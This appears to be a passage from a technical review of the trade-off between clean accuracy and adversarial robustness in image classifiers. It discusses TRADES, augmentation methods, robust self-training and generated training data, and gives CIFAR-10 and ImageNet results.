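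Researchers describe real networks in similar terms. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definitions. A feature is useful if its average product with the label is above some threshold, and robust if this remains true after the worst allowed change to the input. In the example, an attack lowers the average product from 0.90 to 0.84 for the strong feature and from 0.03 to −0.03 for each weak feature. Ordinary training uses any feature that helps on clean examples. Adversarial training discourages the fragile ones, and the network loses the accuracy they provided. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still lists this loss of fragile features among the explanations for the trade-off, and describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

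Tsipras and colleagues found the same pattern in simple linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier. Adding the weakly correlated pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

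They also trained neural networks on increasingly large subsets of three image datasets. With few examples, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As they added examples, the gain shrank and eventually became a loss, which more data did not remove within the size of these datasets.

Evidence from comparing different networks is weaker. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) tested 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust. The networks differ in design, so this result doesn't show that making one of them more robust would lower its clean accuracy.

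The result for the artificial problem depends heavily on the attack changing the best answer. After the shift, the weak features favour the wrong label so strongly that even someone who knew how the data arise would usually choose it. The proof in the previous section, that one model can be optimal for both accuracies, assumes that the best answer stays the same, so the two proofs do not contradict each other. That assumption seems to fit photographs better, because changing each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels, the usual limit on CIFAR-10, rarely changes what a person sees. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also cites a finding by Yang and colleagues that images of different classes in several common datasets usually lie more than twice the attack limit apart, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust should exist.

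Tsipras and colleagues reply that even if such a classifier exists, current networks may owe their accuracy to fragile features, which robust training would still remove. People also do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use cues that people ignore. The reply is plausible, but it supports only the weaker claim that robustness lowers clean accuracy with current methods. It leaves open whether a better method could avoid the loss.

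### How TRADES weighs the two errors

TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, lets the user decide how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the errors that a network makes under attack:

$$\text{adversarial error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Clean error is the share of examples that the network gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share of examples that it gets right but that lie so close to the decision boundary that an allowed alteration can change its answer.

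They illustrate the conflict with inputs between 0 and 1 whose correct label alternates in stripes as wide as the attack limit. The perfect classifier makes no errors on clean inputs, but every input is within reach of a neighbouring stripe, so an attack always succeeds. A classifier that always answers "positive" has no boundary error and is wrong half the time, whether or not it is attacked. In this example, as in the one from Tsipras and colleagues, the attack changes the correct answer.

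TRADES gives each kind of error its own term in the training objective:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{x'} L(f(x), f(x'))\Big]$$

The loss *L(f(x), y)* compares the prediction for the original image with the correct label. The part after β compares the predictions for the original image and its altered version *x′*, which the attack chooses to make the two predictions differ most. This part does not use the correct label, so a larger β pushes the network towards predictions that an attack cannot change, even if they are wrong.

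Zhang, Xing and colleagues trained networks with ten values of β. The table shows four of them, with all accuracies in percent.

| β | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 adversarial | MNIST clean | MNIST adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 99.41 | 91.09 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 99.28 | 94.75 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 99.24 | 95.57 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 99.16 | 95.65 |

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy clearly trades off against robustness, and each point of adversarial accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy as β grows. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises adversarial accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises adversarial accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST, clean accuracy falls by a quarter of a point over the whole range of β, probably because the task is easier.

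The sweep shows how one method behaves as its setting changes, so it does not rule out another method that does better at every setting. TRADES itself improved both clean accuracy and robustness over the standard adversarial training of its time. On a wide network with β = 1, it had 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for standard adversarial training. It still traded away clean accuracy relative to ordinary training, which reached 95.29% on the same network design.

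Later comparisons are less favourable to TRADES. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, compiled results under AutoAttack, with standard adversarial training stopped at its best point. On the wide network, TRADES had lower clean accuracy than standard adversarial training (84.65% against 85.90%) and lower adversarial accuracy (53.08% against 53.42%). On a smaller network, its adversarial accuracy was 0.8 points higher and its clean accuracy 1.3 points lower.

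### Harder augmentation within adversarial training

Adversarial training can also use ordinary augmentation, for example by rotating or cropping an image before attacking it. Li and Spratling studied how hard the augmentation should be to prevent robust overfitting, in which adversarial accuracy late in training keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. With only flips and crops, one of their networks reached 48.21% accuracy under AutoAttack and then dropped to 42.46% by the end of training.

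They measure the hardness of an alteration using a network that went through adversarial training without augmentation:

$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{adversarial accuracy on the original test images}}{\text{adversarial accuracy on the altered test images}}$$

This network had 46.93% adversarial accuracy on the original images. Rotating them by 12 degrees lowered it to about 35%, a hardness of 1.34, and rotating them by 31 degrees lowered it to about 15%, a hardness of 3.12. Li and Spratling used hardness to put different alterations on a common seven-level scale. At level 3, a rotation of 12 degrees, a shift of 4 pixels and a blanked-out square 9 pixels wide are about equally hard.

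They tested 12 alterations: horizontal and vertical shear, horizontal and vertical shift, rotation, colour, sharpness, brightness, contrast, solarising (which inverts bright pixels), blanking out a square, and a new kind of crop called Cropshift. Each training run used one alteration at one level. The blanked-out square also stayed in the same place throughout training, so that only hardness changed between runs.

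As hardness increases, the results fall roughly into three phases. At low hardness, clean and adversarial accuracy both rise, though only for some alterations, such as Cropshift at levels 1 and 2. At moderate hardness, clean accuracy falls while adversarial accuracy keeps rising. At high hardness, both fall, even though robust overfitting keeps shrinking.

Colour changes and shifts did not follow this pattern. Li and Spratling suggest that a larger shift adds little difficulty because objects in CIFAR-10 photographs are usually in the middle, so shifts mostly remove background. They consider this a flaw in their measure, because an alteration can make test images easier to attack without making training images harder to learn.

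They explain the phases by model capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern the network can fit. A network with spare capacity benefits from harder data. When the data become too hard to fit, clean accuracy drops, but adversarial accuracy can still rise because the network overfits less. If the data become harder still, the poor fit eventually outweighs the benefit of less overfitting.

If this is right, the same augmentation should affect small and large networks differently. The next table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent, at the end of training with flips and crops, AutoAugment (a mix of alterations found by automatic search), or TrivialAugment (a similar mix that needs no search).

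| Augmentation | Small network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 78.96 / 43.84 | 83.99 / 42.46 |
| AutoAugment | 74.93 / 43.28 | 84.04 / 48.71 |
| TrivialAugment | 73.37 / 41.92 | 82.26 / 48.62 |

TrivialAugment lowered both clean and adversarial accuracy on the small network. On the larger one, it lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points and raised adversarial accuracy by 6.2 points. The best size for a blanked-out square was 8 by 8 pixels for the small network and 20 by 20 for the larger one. The networks differ in design as well as size, but making the small one ten times wider raised its best clean accuracy with flips and crops from 78.37% to 85.90% and its best adversarial accuracy from 45.11% to 53.42%.

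Limited capacity therefore seems to explain part of the loss in clean accuracy. This part should shrink as networks grow, whereas no classifier of any size can avoid the conflict in the artificial problem. The wide network's clean accuracy was still about 9 points below the 95.29% that Zhang, Xing and colleagues report for ordinary training of that design.

Li and Spratling scored the 12 single alterations with a 50-step attack instead of AutoAttack, which could make some of them look more robust than they are. This happened with AutoAugment in an earlier study, which reported that it eliminated robust overfitting and greatly increased robustness. When Li and Spratling repeated the experiment, AutoAugment beat flips and crops late in training under a ten-step attack, but that attack missed many of the errors. Under AutoAttack, AutoAugment's final score on the larger network was 48.71%, barely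 above the 48.21% that flips and crops had reached at their best point. On the small network it was lower (43.28% against 45.11%). AutoAugment did prevent most of the late decline, so the finding about overfitting holds up better than the finding about robustness. The AutoAttack results in the table above also support a fall in both accuracies at high hardness, so the evidence for that fall does not come only from the weaker attack.

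### Diversity can raise both accuracies

In the same study, Li and Spratling varied diversity while keeping hardness roughly constant, and clean and adversarial accuracy usually both rose. In one test, the training procedure picked an alteration for each image from a pool, and both accuracies rose as the pool grew to ten types, most clearly at the higher hardness levels. In another, letting the blanked-out square or the crop vary in position raised both at almost every level. Varying the strength around the same average raised clean accuracy for almost all alterations, but clearly raised adversarial accuracy only for blanked-out squares, Cropshift and rotation.

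*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) found the same for images that record many wavelengths of light at each pixel. Adding more types of alteration raised both clean and robust accuracy, while single alterations mostly did not help.

Li and Spratling conclude that augmentation for adversarial training should be as diverse as possible, with its hardness adjusted to the network. Earlier work on ordinary training recommended increasing both diversity and hardness. The difference may arise because adversarial training already uses much of the network's capacity.

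Cropshift follows from this advice. The standard crop adds a border to the image and cuts out a piece of the original size. Cropshift cuts out a random region and places it at a random position on a black background, which gives many more combinations at the same hardness. Li and Spratling combined Cropshift with flips, one colour or shape change, and random erasing in a scheme called IDBH. They chose its settings by searching for the highest adversarial accuracy.

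On the larger network, flips and crops gave 82.50% clean and 48.21% adversarial accuracy at their best point. A weaker version of IDBH gave 84.98% and 50.34%, and a stronger version gave 83.96% and 50.74%. Both versions improved both accuracies by more than the variation over three runs, which had standard deviations below 0.6. Diversity raised both accuracies, but the trade-off that comes with hardness remained, since the stronger version had about one point less clean accuracy than the weaker one and 0.4 points more adversarial accuracy.

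IDBH applies the same scheme to every image throughout training. Li, Qiu and Spratling (2024), in *AROID*, instead train a second network, called the policy network, alongside the main one. It looks at each image and gives a probability to each possible flip, crop, colour or shape change, and erasure. The method tries several combinations per image, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score for hardness is

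$$\big[L(\text{altered, attacked}) - L(\text{altered})\big] - \lambda\,\big[L_0(\text{altered}) - L_0(\text{original})\big]$$

where *L* is the loss of the main network and *L*₀ is the loss of a fixed network trained without augmentation. The left bracket rewards alterations that make the image easier to attack. The right one penalises alterations that make it hard to recognise at all. Suppose an attack raises the loss on a rotated image from 0.8 to 2.0, and the rotation raises the fixed network's loss from 0.3 to 0.8. With λ = 0.4 the score is 1.2 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.0. A nearly blank image might have losses of 3.0 and 3.1 before and after the attack and raise the fixed network's loss from 0.3 to 3.5, for a score of about −1.2. The fixed network therefore protects against spoiled images in much the same way as Suzuki's teacher. A separate term keeps the policy network from giving any alteration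 too much or too little probability, which preserves diversity.

The following table shows the clean accuracy and the accuracy under AutoAttack, both in percent, that Li and colleagues report. A vision transformer is a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Augmentation | CIFAR-10, wide network | CIFAR-10, vision transformer | CIFAR-100, wide network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 85.83 / 52.26 | 83.04 / 46.72 | 61.44 / 27.98 |
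| AutoAugment | 87.71 / 54.60 | 81.96 / 47.47 | 64.10 / 29.08 |
| IDBH | 88.61 / 55.29 | 85.09 / 49.63 | 60.93 / 29.03 |
| AROID | 88.99 / 55.91 | 87.34 / 51.25 | 64.44 / 29.75 |

AROID improved both clean accuracy and robustness over flips and crops in all three settings, and in two others with a smaller network and a different dataset. IDBH and AutoAugment each produced a trade-off in one setting. AROID's advantage over IDBH is small on the wide CIFAR-10 network, but its policy search took about 10 hours on a smaller network, compared with 413 for IDBH. Both papers use test-set accuracy to choose the best point in training, which probably inflates every method's results slightly.

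AROID also works well with TRADES, raising clean accuracy from 83.01% to 84.04% and adversarial accuracy from 49.10% to 51.33%. AutoAugment lowered both in the same test.

### Recent methods shrink the cost

Two methods from 2026 treat difficult training images more gently. Lee and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes difficult images much harder to learn while barely affecting easy ones. In a simple classifier that turns a score into a probability for the correct label, a difficult image with a score of 0.5 has a probability of 62%, and an attack that lowers the score by 1 reduces this to 38%. For an easy image with a score of 4, the same attack reduces the probability only from 98% to 95%.

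Experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this account. After 100 passes through the data, when training switches to smaller weight updates, the network began to classify attacked versions of the 10,000 hardest images correctly, and its adversarial accuracy on the test images began to fall quickly. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images did not change, so Lee and colleagues conclude that the network was memorising the hard ones. Dropping hard images after those 100 passes raised adversarial accuracy by more than the same change raised clean accuracy in ordinary training. Because it is difficult to know how many to drop, their method keeps all the images and softens the labels, so that the network aims for less certainty on harder ones. This mainly raises adversarial accuracy and may not recover the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training.

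Wang, Ye and colleagues study images near the decision boundary, which the network classifies correctly but misclassifies after an attack of one-tenth the usual size. Training with weaker attacks on these images hardly affected adversarial accuracy, and a suitable strength raised clean accuracy. Weaker attacks on the other images greatly reduced adversarial accuracy. Their method, RAAT, therefore uses weaker attacks only on the images near the boundary. It also creates two augmented versions of each image, attacks both and blends the results. An extra loss term pushes the network's prediction for this blend toward a blend of its predictions for the two unattacked versions.

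The table compares RAAT with standard adversarial training, again giving clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and network | Standard adversarial training | RAAT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller | 82.92 / 46.74 | 83.69 / 47.94 |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 87.49 / 50.96 | 87.54 / 51.76 |
| CIFAR-100, smaller | 56.56 / 25.02 | 58.53 / 25.65 |
| CIFAR-100, wider | 59.95 / 27.27 | 59.89 / 27.81 |

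The smaller networks improved on both measures. On the wider ones, the differences in clean accuracy were within the variation between runs, so only adversarial accuracy improved. The two measures still conflict in a second version of the method, which uses a different loss. On the wider CIFAR-10 network, its adversarial accuracy was 52.10%, 0.3 points higher than RAAT's, but its clean accuracy was 82.80%, almost 5 points lower.

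Wang, Ye and colleagues also combined RAAT with a stronger existing method and compared it with 11 others on CIFAR-10. The combination had the best average of clean accuracy (82.76%) and adversarial accuracy (51.65%). The 11 did not include IDBH. In 2023, the weaker version of IDBH had already reached 84.18% and 51.73% on the same type of network with weight averaging, which averages a network's weights over the later part of training. The training setups differ, but the comparison suggests that well-chosen augmentation reduces the loss of clean accuracy at least as much as changing how the attack treats difficult images.

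Another approach is to vary the strength of the attack during training and include unaltered images. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports 94.19% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a wide network, and 48.27% under attacks that change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. Doubling the weight on unaltered images raised clean accuracy to 94.56% and lowered adversarial accuracy to 46.63%. On a smaller network, the same change raised both accuracies. Bunzel lists 96.0% clean accuracy for an ordinary network of the same wide design, so clean accuracy is still about 1.5 to 2 points lower with this approach.

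Augmentation alone leaves a larger gap. On the wide CIFAR-10 network, AROID raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training from 85.83% to 88.99%, which closed about a third of the gap to the 95.29% for ordinary training. This probably overstates the progress, because better augmentation would also help the ordinary network. Bunzel found that the gap between robust networks and the best ordinary ones narrowed over the years but was still more than 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on ImageNet in the latest year covered.

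## The view that the cost comes from too little data

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and most of the robust networks in the last section learned from those images alone. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, argue that this shortage explains much of the lost clean accuracy. They assume that tiny pixel changes don't alter the correct answer, so a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Networks should also be flexible enough to represent such a classifier, since they can fit even randomly assigned labels perfectly. The remaining difficulty is finding it from a limited number of examples.

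Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 narrowed as the training set grew, as their explanation predicts. Tsipras and colleagues, however, had found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy with few examples and reduced it with more. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Min and colleagues in which, for weak attacks, the gap first widens with more data and then closes. For attacks strong enough to change the correct answer, it never closes. The two experiments may have covered different parts of such a curve, which would reconcile their results, but both were limited by the size of their datasets.

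### How correctly labelled data can raise clean error

It seems odd that extra examples with correct labels could do any harm. Raghunathan and colleagues show how this happens in linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature of the input by a weight and adding up the results. With fewer examples than features, infinitely many sets of weights fit the examples exactly. Minimum-norm regression picks the set with the smallest sum of squares:

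$$\hat\theta_{\text{std}} = \arg\min_\theta \{\|\theta\| : X\theta = y\} \qquad \hat\theta_{\text{aug}} = \arg\min_\theta \{\|\theta\| : X\theta = y,\; X_{\text{ext}}\theta = y_{\text{ext}}\}$$

The first fit uses the original examples *X* and the second also uses their variants *X*_ext. Every label, including those of the variants, comes exactly from a true set of weights θ*, so a perfect predictor exists. The clean error of a fit is

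$$L(\theta) = (\theta - \theta^*)^\top \Sigma\, (\theta - \theta^*)$$

where the matrix Σ records how much the features vary, and vary together, in ordinary inputs. A wrong weight costs more on a feature that varies a lot.

In a small constructed example, the true weights are (1, 0, 2), and the clean error is the sum of the squared errors in the three weights, multiplied by 1, 10 and 1 respectively. The only training input is (1, 0, 0). The alteration adds (−2, 1, 1) to an input, which never changes the label because −2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 0. The variant of the training input is therefore (−1, 1, 1), and both have the label 1.

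Without the variant in the training set, the training input fixes the first weight at 1 and the minimum-norm rule sets the others to zero, so the fit is (1, 0, 0). The third weight is off by 2 and the others are correct, so the clean error is 4. On the variant, the fit predicts −1 instead of 1, which is a squared error of 4.

With the variant, the second and third weights must also add up to 2. The sum of squares is smallest when these two weights are equal, so the fit is (1, 1, 1). Its error on the variant is zero, but its clean error is 10 × 1² + 1² = 11. The variant was correct, but it fixed only the sum of the two weights. The preference for small weights then moved the second weight away from its true value of zero, and errors in that weight add the most to clean error.

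For the general case, write *v* for the change in the weights that the variants cause and *w* for the difference that remains between the new fit and the true weights. The old fit is off by *v* + *w* and the new one by *w*. Subtracting the two errors gives the theorem of Raghunathan and colleagues:

$$L(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}) - L(\hat\theta_{\text{aug}}) = v^\top \Sigma v + 2\,w^\top \Sigma v$$

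The first term is never negative. The second is negative when the change moves weights that strongly affect the error in the wrong direction, and the variants do harm when this negative term is larger in size than the first. In the example, *v* = (0, 1, 1) and *w* = (0, −1, 1), so the difference is 11 − 18 = −7, which matches 4 − 11.

Raghunathan and colleagues also list conditions under which augmentation cannot raise the clean error. One is that Σ is the identity matrix, so all weight errors count equally. In the example, the clean error would then fall from 4 to 2, and augmentation would raise it only if the second feature counted more than three times as much as the others. Another condition is that the original and altered examples together determine every weight, so there is no longer a shortage of data. Adding a single example also cannot raise the error if that example points along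 an eigenvector of Σ, which here includes any example with only one non-zero feature.

Their staircase example may be closer to what happens in a network. The true function is a staircase, and a straight line through a few training points follows it fairly well. Adding slightly shifted copies of each point, with the same label, forces the fitted curve to be flat around the points. The smoothest curve that does this is far from the true function at the edges, where there are few training points. This added error shrinks as the number of training points grows.

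### Robust self-training

The minimum-norm rule treats all weights alike because it does not use Σ. Unlabelled inputs can supply that information, since they show how much each feature varies. Several groups proposed robust self-training in 2019 to improve robustness. It uses unlabelled inputs in two steps.

1. Train a model in the ordinary way on the labelled examples, and use it to label the unlabelled ones.
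2. Train a second model on both sets, with one loss for predicting the labels and another for keeping predictions the same under the allowed alterations.

For linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues study a stricter version. The second model must fit the labelled examples exactly, and applying the alterations to any input, labelled or not, must not change its prediction. Among the models that meet these conditions, the method picks the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the first model's. The analysis assumes unlimited unlabelled inputs, so Σ is known exactly.

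In the example, the conditions again fix the first weight at 1 and the sum of the other two at 2. Because the first model had both of those at zero, the method now minimises 10 times the square of the second weight plus the square of the third. This makes the third weight ten times the second, so the fit is (1, 2/11, 20/11). The second and third weights are each off by 2/11, so the clean error is 11 × (2/11)² = 4/11, or about 0.36.

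The next table compares the three fits on new inputs, assuming each feature of the ordinary inputs averages zero. The last column shows the results when the alteration is applied twice.

| Fit | Weights | Ordinary inputs | Altered | Altered twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training input only | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| With its variant | (1, 1, 1) | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Robust self-training | (1, 2/11, 20/11) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

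Adding the variant makes the fit insensitive to the alteration, but the new fit's error is so large that it does worse than the original fit even on inputs altered once. It does better only when the alteration is larger, and in that case there is a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Robust self-training has the lowest error in every column.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this holds in general for noiseless linear regression. Robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the first model, and its worst-case error equals its clean error. Because the true weights meet the conditions on the second model, moving from the first fit to the nearest fit that meets them cannot increase the distance, as defined by Σ, to the true weights. The first model's labels can be wrong, as they are here, because they are only used to choose among fits that already meet the conditions.

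The CIFAR-10 experiments used 500,000 unlabelled photographs from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. The table gives a wide network's accuracy in percent. Adversarial accuracy is measured under a 20-step attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 |
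| Adversarial, with robust self-training | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| TRADES, with robust self-training | 89.7 | 63.1 |

Robust self-training substantially raised both clean and robust accuracy. Combined with standard adversarial training, it recovered 4.5 of the 7.9 points of clean accuracy that the network had lost. The guarantee for linear regression did not fully hold for the network, since clean accuracy was still 3.4 points below ordinary training and 4.6 points below ordinary training with the same unlabelled images. With smaller attacks, robust self-training had lower clean error than ordinary training at every training set size. The gain was about three times as large with little labelled data as with a lot, as expected if a shortage of data causes the loss.

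Keeping the new model's predictions close to the first model's seems to matter as much as the extra images. An earlier method used the same unlabelled images only to make predictions stable, without labels from a first model, and reached 83.2% clean and 56.5% adversarial accuracy. Its clean accuracy was slightly lower than that of TRADES without unlabelled images.

Robust self-training also helped with rotations and shifts, where training on hard variants does little harm to clean accuracy. On a smaller network, ordinary training gave 94.6% clean and 0.2% worst-case accuracy, while worst-of-10 training gave 95.0% and 73.9%. Adding robust self-training to worst-of-10 improved both clean and worst-case accuracy, to 95.8% and 75.1%.

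### Generated images

Robust self-training needs ten times as many unlabelled photographs as labelled ones, and the two sets must resemble each other. Altered copies require no extra photographs, but before 2021 several groups had found that augmentation beyond flips and crops did not help adversarial training. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) found that it helps when combined with weight averaging. On a wide network, four methods that cover part of an image raised clean accuracy by 1.54 points on average. One of them, CutMix, which pastes in a patch from another image, raised adversarial accuracy by 3.06 points. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that averaging works like a vote between versions of the network from different moments in training, which are equally accurate but make different mistakes. This requires the versions to stay accurate,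 and CutMix prevents the late decline in adversarial accuracy that occurs with flips and crops.

Altered copies stay close to the images they come from. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) checked this in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier version of the same work, by finding the nearest neighbour of each altered image in a network's internal representation. These neighbours came mostly from the training set, while those of photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images were spread evenly over the training and test sets. But the owners of that collection had withdrawn it because it contained offensive images.

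In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) used robust self-training with generated images in place of collected unlabelled photographs. They trained a generative model, which produces new images resembling its training data, on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. An ordinary classifier with 95.68% accuracy labelled the generated images, and they then trained a robust network on a mixture of these and the originals.

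The generator learned from the same 50,000 images as the classifier, so it is not obvious why its output should help. According to Gowal and colleagues, it would help if the classifier that supplies the labels is right on realistic images and the generator produces images in the same proportions as the real distribution. For a network of unlimited capacity, the generator need not match those proportions, as long as every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing and the generator does not produce images that happen to fool the labelling classifier.

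The weaker version of this view would explain a surprising result. Researchers fitted a simple bell-shaped distribution to the pixels of each class and drew a million images from it. The images were little more than coloured blurs, but mixing them with original images raised adversarial accuracy from 54.44% to 55.37%. The gain is small, but the standard deviation over ten baseline networks was only 0.39 percentage points. The labels need not be perfect either. A wide network still reached 58.15% adversarial accuracy using images from a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step, with labels from a classifier that was only 74.47% accurate.

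Later work kept the procedure but used better generators, larger networks and more images. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a newer diffusion model. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a larger network on 500 million images. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, also added a loss term to adversarial training. The term pulls the classifier's representation of an attacked image towards the diffusion model's internal representation of the original.

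The table shows their best CIFAR-10 results in percent. Adversarial accuracy is under AutoAttack, to which Gowal and colleagues add another attack.

| Source | Network | Generated images | Clean | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, baseline | Wide, 70 layers | None | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| Gowal and colleagues | Wide, 70 layers | 1 million | 86.94 | 63.58 |
| Gowal and colleagues | Wide, 70 layers | 100 million | 88.74 | 66.10 |
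| Wang, Pang and colleagues | Wide, 70 layers | 50 million | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | Wide, 94 layers | 500 million | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| Huang and colleagues | Vision transformer | 50 million | 95.13 | 72.03 |

Clean and adversarial accuracy rose together at every step except the last, where adversarial accuracy fell by 1.7 points on a different type of network. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that each gain in robustness must lower clean accuracy. It would be expected if the earlier networks had too little data, although larger networks and longer training also contributed to the gains.

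The kind of image seems to have mattered more for clean accuracy than the number of images. Gowal and colleagues trained a smaller wide network on 1 million images and reached 85.97% clean accuracy and 60.73% adversarial accuracy. With 100 million images, the figures were 87.50% and 63.38%. Huang and colleagues report that the same design reached 91.12% and 63.35% with only 1 million images from the newer generator. The set-ups differ in other details, but the better generator appears to have raised clean accuracy more than a hundredfold increase in images did.

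The generator can help even without any generated images. When Huang and colleagues added only their extra loss term to adversarial training, clean accuracy on a wide network rose from 84.62% to 89.18% and adversarial accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%. Their diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the information was already in those images, and adversarial training on its own did not extract it. The cost attributed to too little data may therefore come partly from a training method that makes poor use of the data it has.

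Whether any loss of clean accuracy remains depends on which ordinary networks are used for comparison. Ordinary wide networks score between 95.3% and 96.0%, so 95.13% comes close. The best ordinary networks of any design reach 99.5%. The most robust CIFAR-10 network that Bunzel lists has 75.28% adversarial accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, which is 5.9 points below the best ordinary networks.

Results on other datasets are less favourable. In Gowal and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-100, a million generated images raised adversarial accuracy from 30.03% to 33.49% but lowered clean accuracy from 60.86% to 60.46%. On ImageNet, clean accuracy rose only from 68.74% to 68.78%, and adversarial accuracy from 44.44% to 45.30%. Huang and colleagues got larger gains on ImageNet with 4 million generated images and networks already trained on other photographs. One of these networks improved from 71.91%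 clean and 49.40% adversarial accuracy to 74.40% and 54.34%, and then to 76.30% and 56.42% with the extra loss term.

ImageNet is a problem for the view that too little data is the main obstacle. It has more than twenty times as many training images as CIFAR-10, yet in Bunzel's comparison the average loss of clean accuracy was about a percentage point larger on ImageNet. ImageNet's images are bigger and it has 1,000 classes instead of ten, so it may need far more data. Without an estimate of how much more, the ImageNet results can't settle whether the view is correct.

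### The plateau near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far more data and larger networks could go. They trained wide networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images each, using generators of different quality. They measured quality by FID, which compares generated and real images in a network's internal representation. A lower FID is better, and theirs ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. One of the formulas that they fitted to the results is

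$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here *L* is a test loss that combines clean and attacked images, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink to zero as the network and the dataset grow, but the last one does not. Both *B* and *E* depend on FID. For a generator with an FID of 1.76, *E* was 0.56. For a perfect generator it would be 0.48, which corresponds to a limit of about 90% accuracy under attack.

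Reaching human-level robustness on CIFAR-10 would be impractical. By one estimate, it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Better allocation of the same computing power helps a little. A network with 79 million weights that trained on more images reached 93.11% clean and 71.59% adversarial accuracy, compared with 93.25% and 70.69% for the 267-million-weight network of Wang, Pang and colleagues.

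To find out why the limit is not 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team classified both the original and attacked versions, and were about 25 points less accurate on the attacked ones. If people would get all the other attacked images right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the attacked version no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Without the invalid images, the network's adversarial accuracy would be 79.49%.

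Three people from the research team are a small sample, and the agreement between the two 90% figures could be partly luck. But the finding weakens the premise that small pixel changes never alter the correct answer. An attack on a strong robust network seemed to alter it for about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images, and more data cannot remove such errors. In preliminary results, attacks during training also produced invalid images, so the network learns some wrong labels. That could also lower clean accuracy, although Bartoldson and colleagues did not estimate a separate limit for it.

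In their experiments, better images gave a lower loss at every amount of computing power. With the worst generator, the best number of training images grew only about 1.9-fold for each tenfold increase in computing power, compared with 2.7-fold for a good one. When the images are poor, a network overfits to them sooner, and additional computing power is better used for a larger network.

However, FID may not capture the property that matters. In Gowal and colleagues' comparison of generators, StyleGAN2 had a better FID than the diffusion model (2.57 against 3.15), but a network trained with its images had lower adversarial accuracy (58.17% against 60.73%). The diffusion model's images were spread slightly more evenly around the training and test images, which suggests that coverage matters as well as realism. Huang and colleagues also doubt that image quality is the main reason generated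 images work. They point out that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and found that networks trained on generated images need fewer dimensions of their internal representation to classify well, but they leave the question open.

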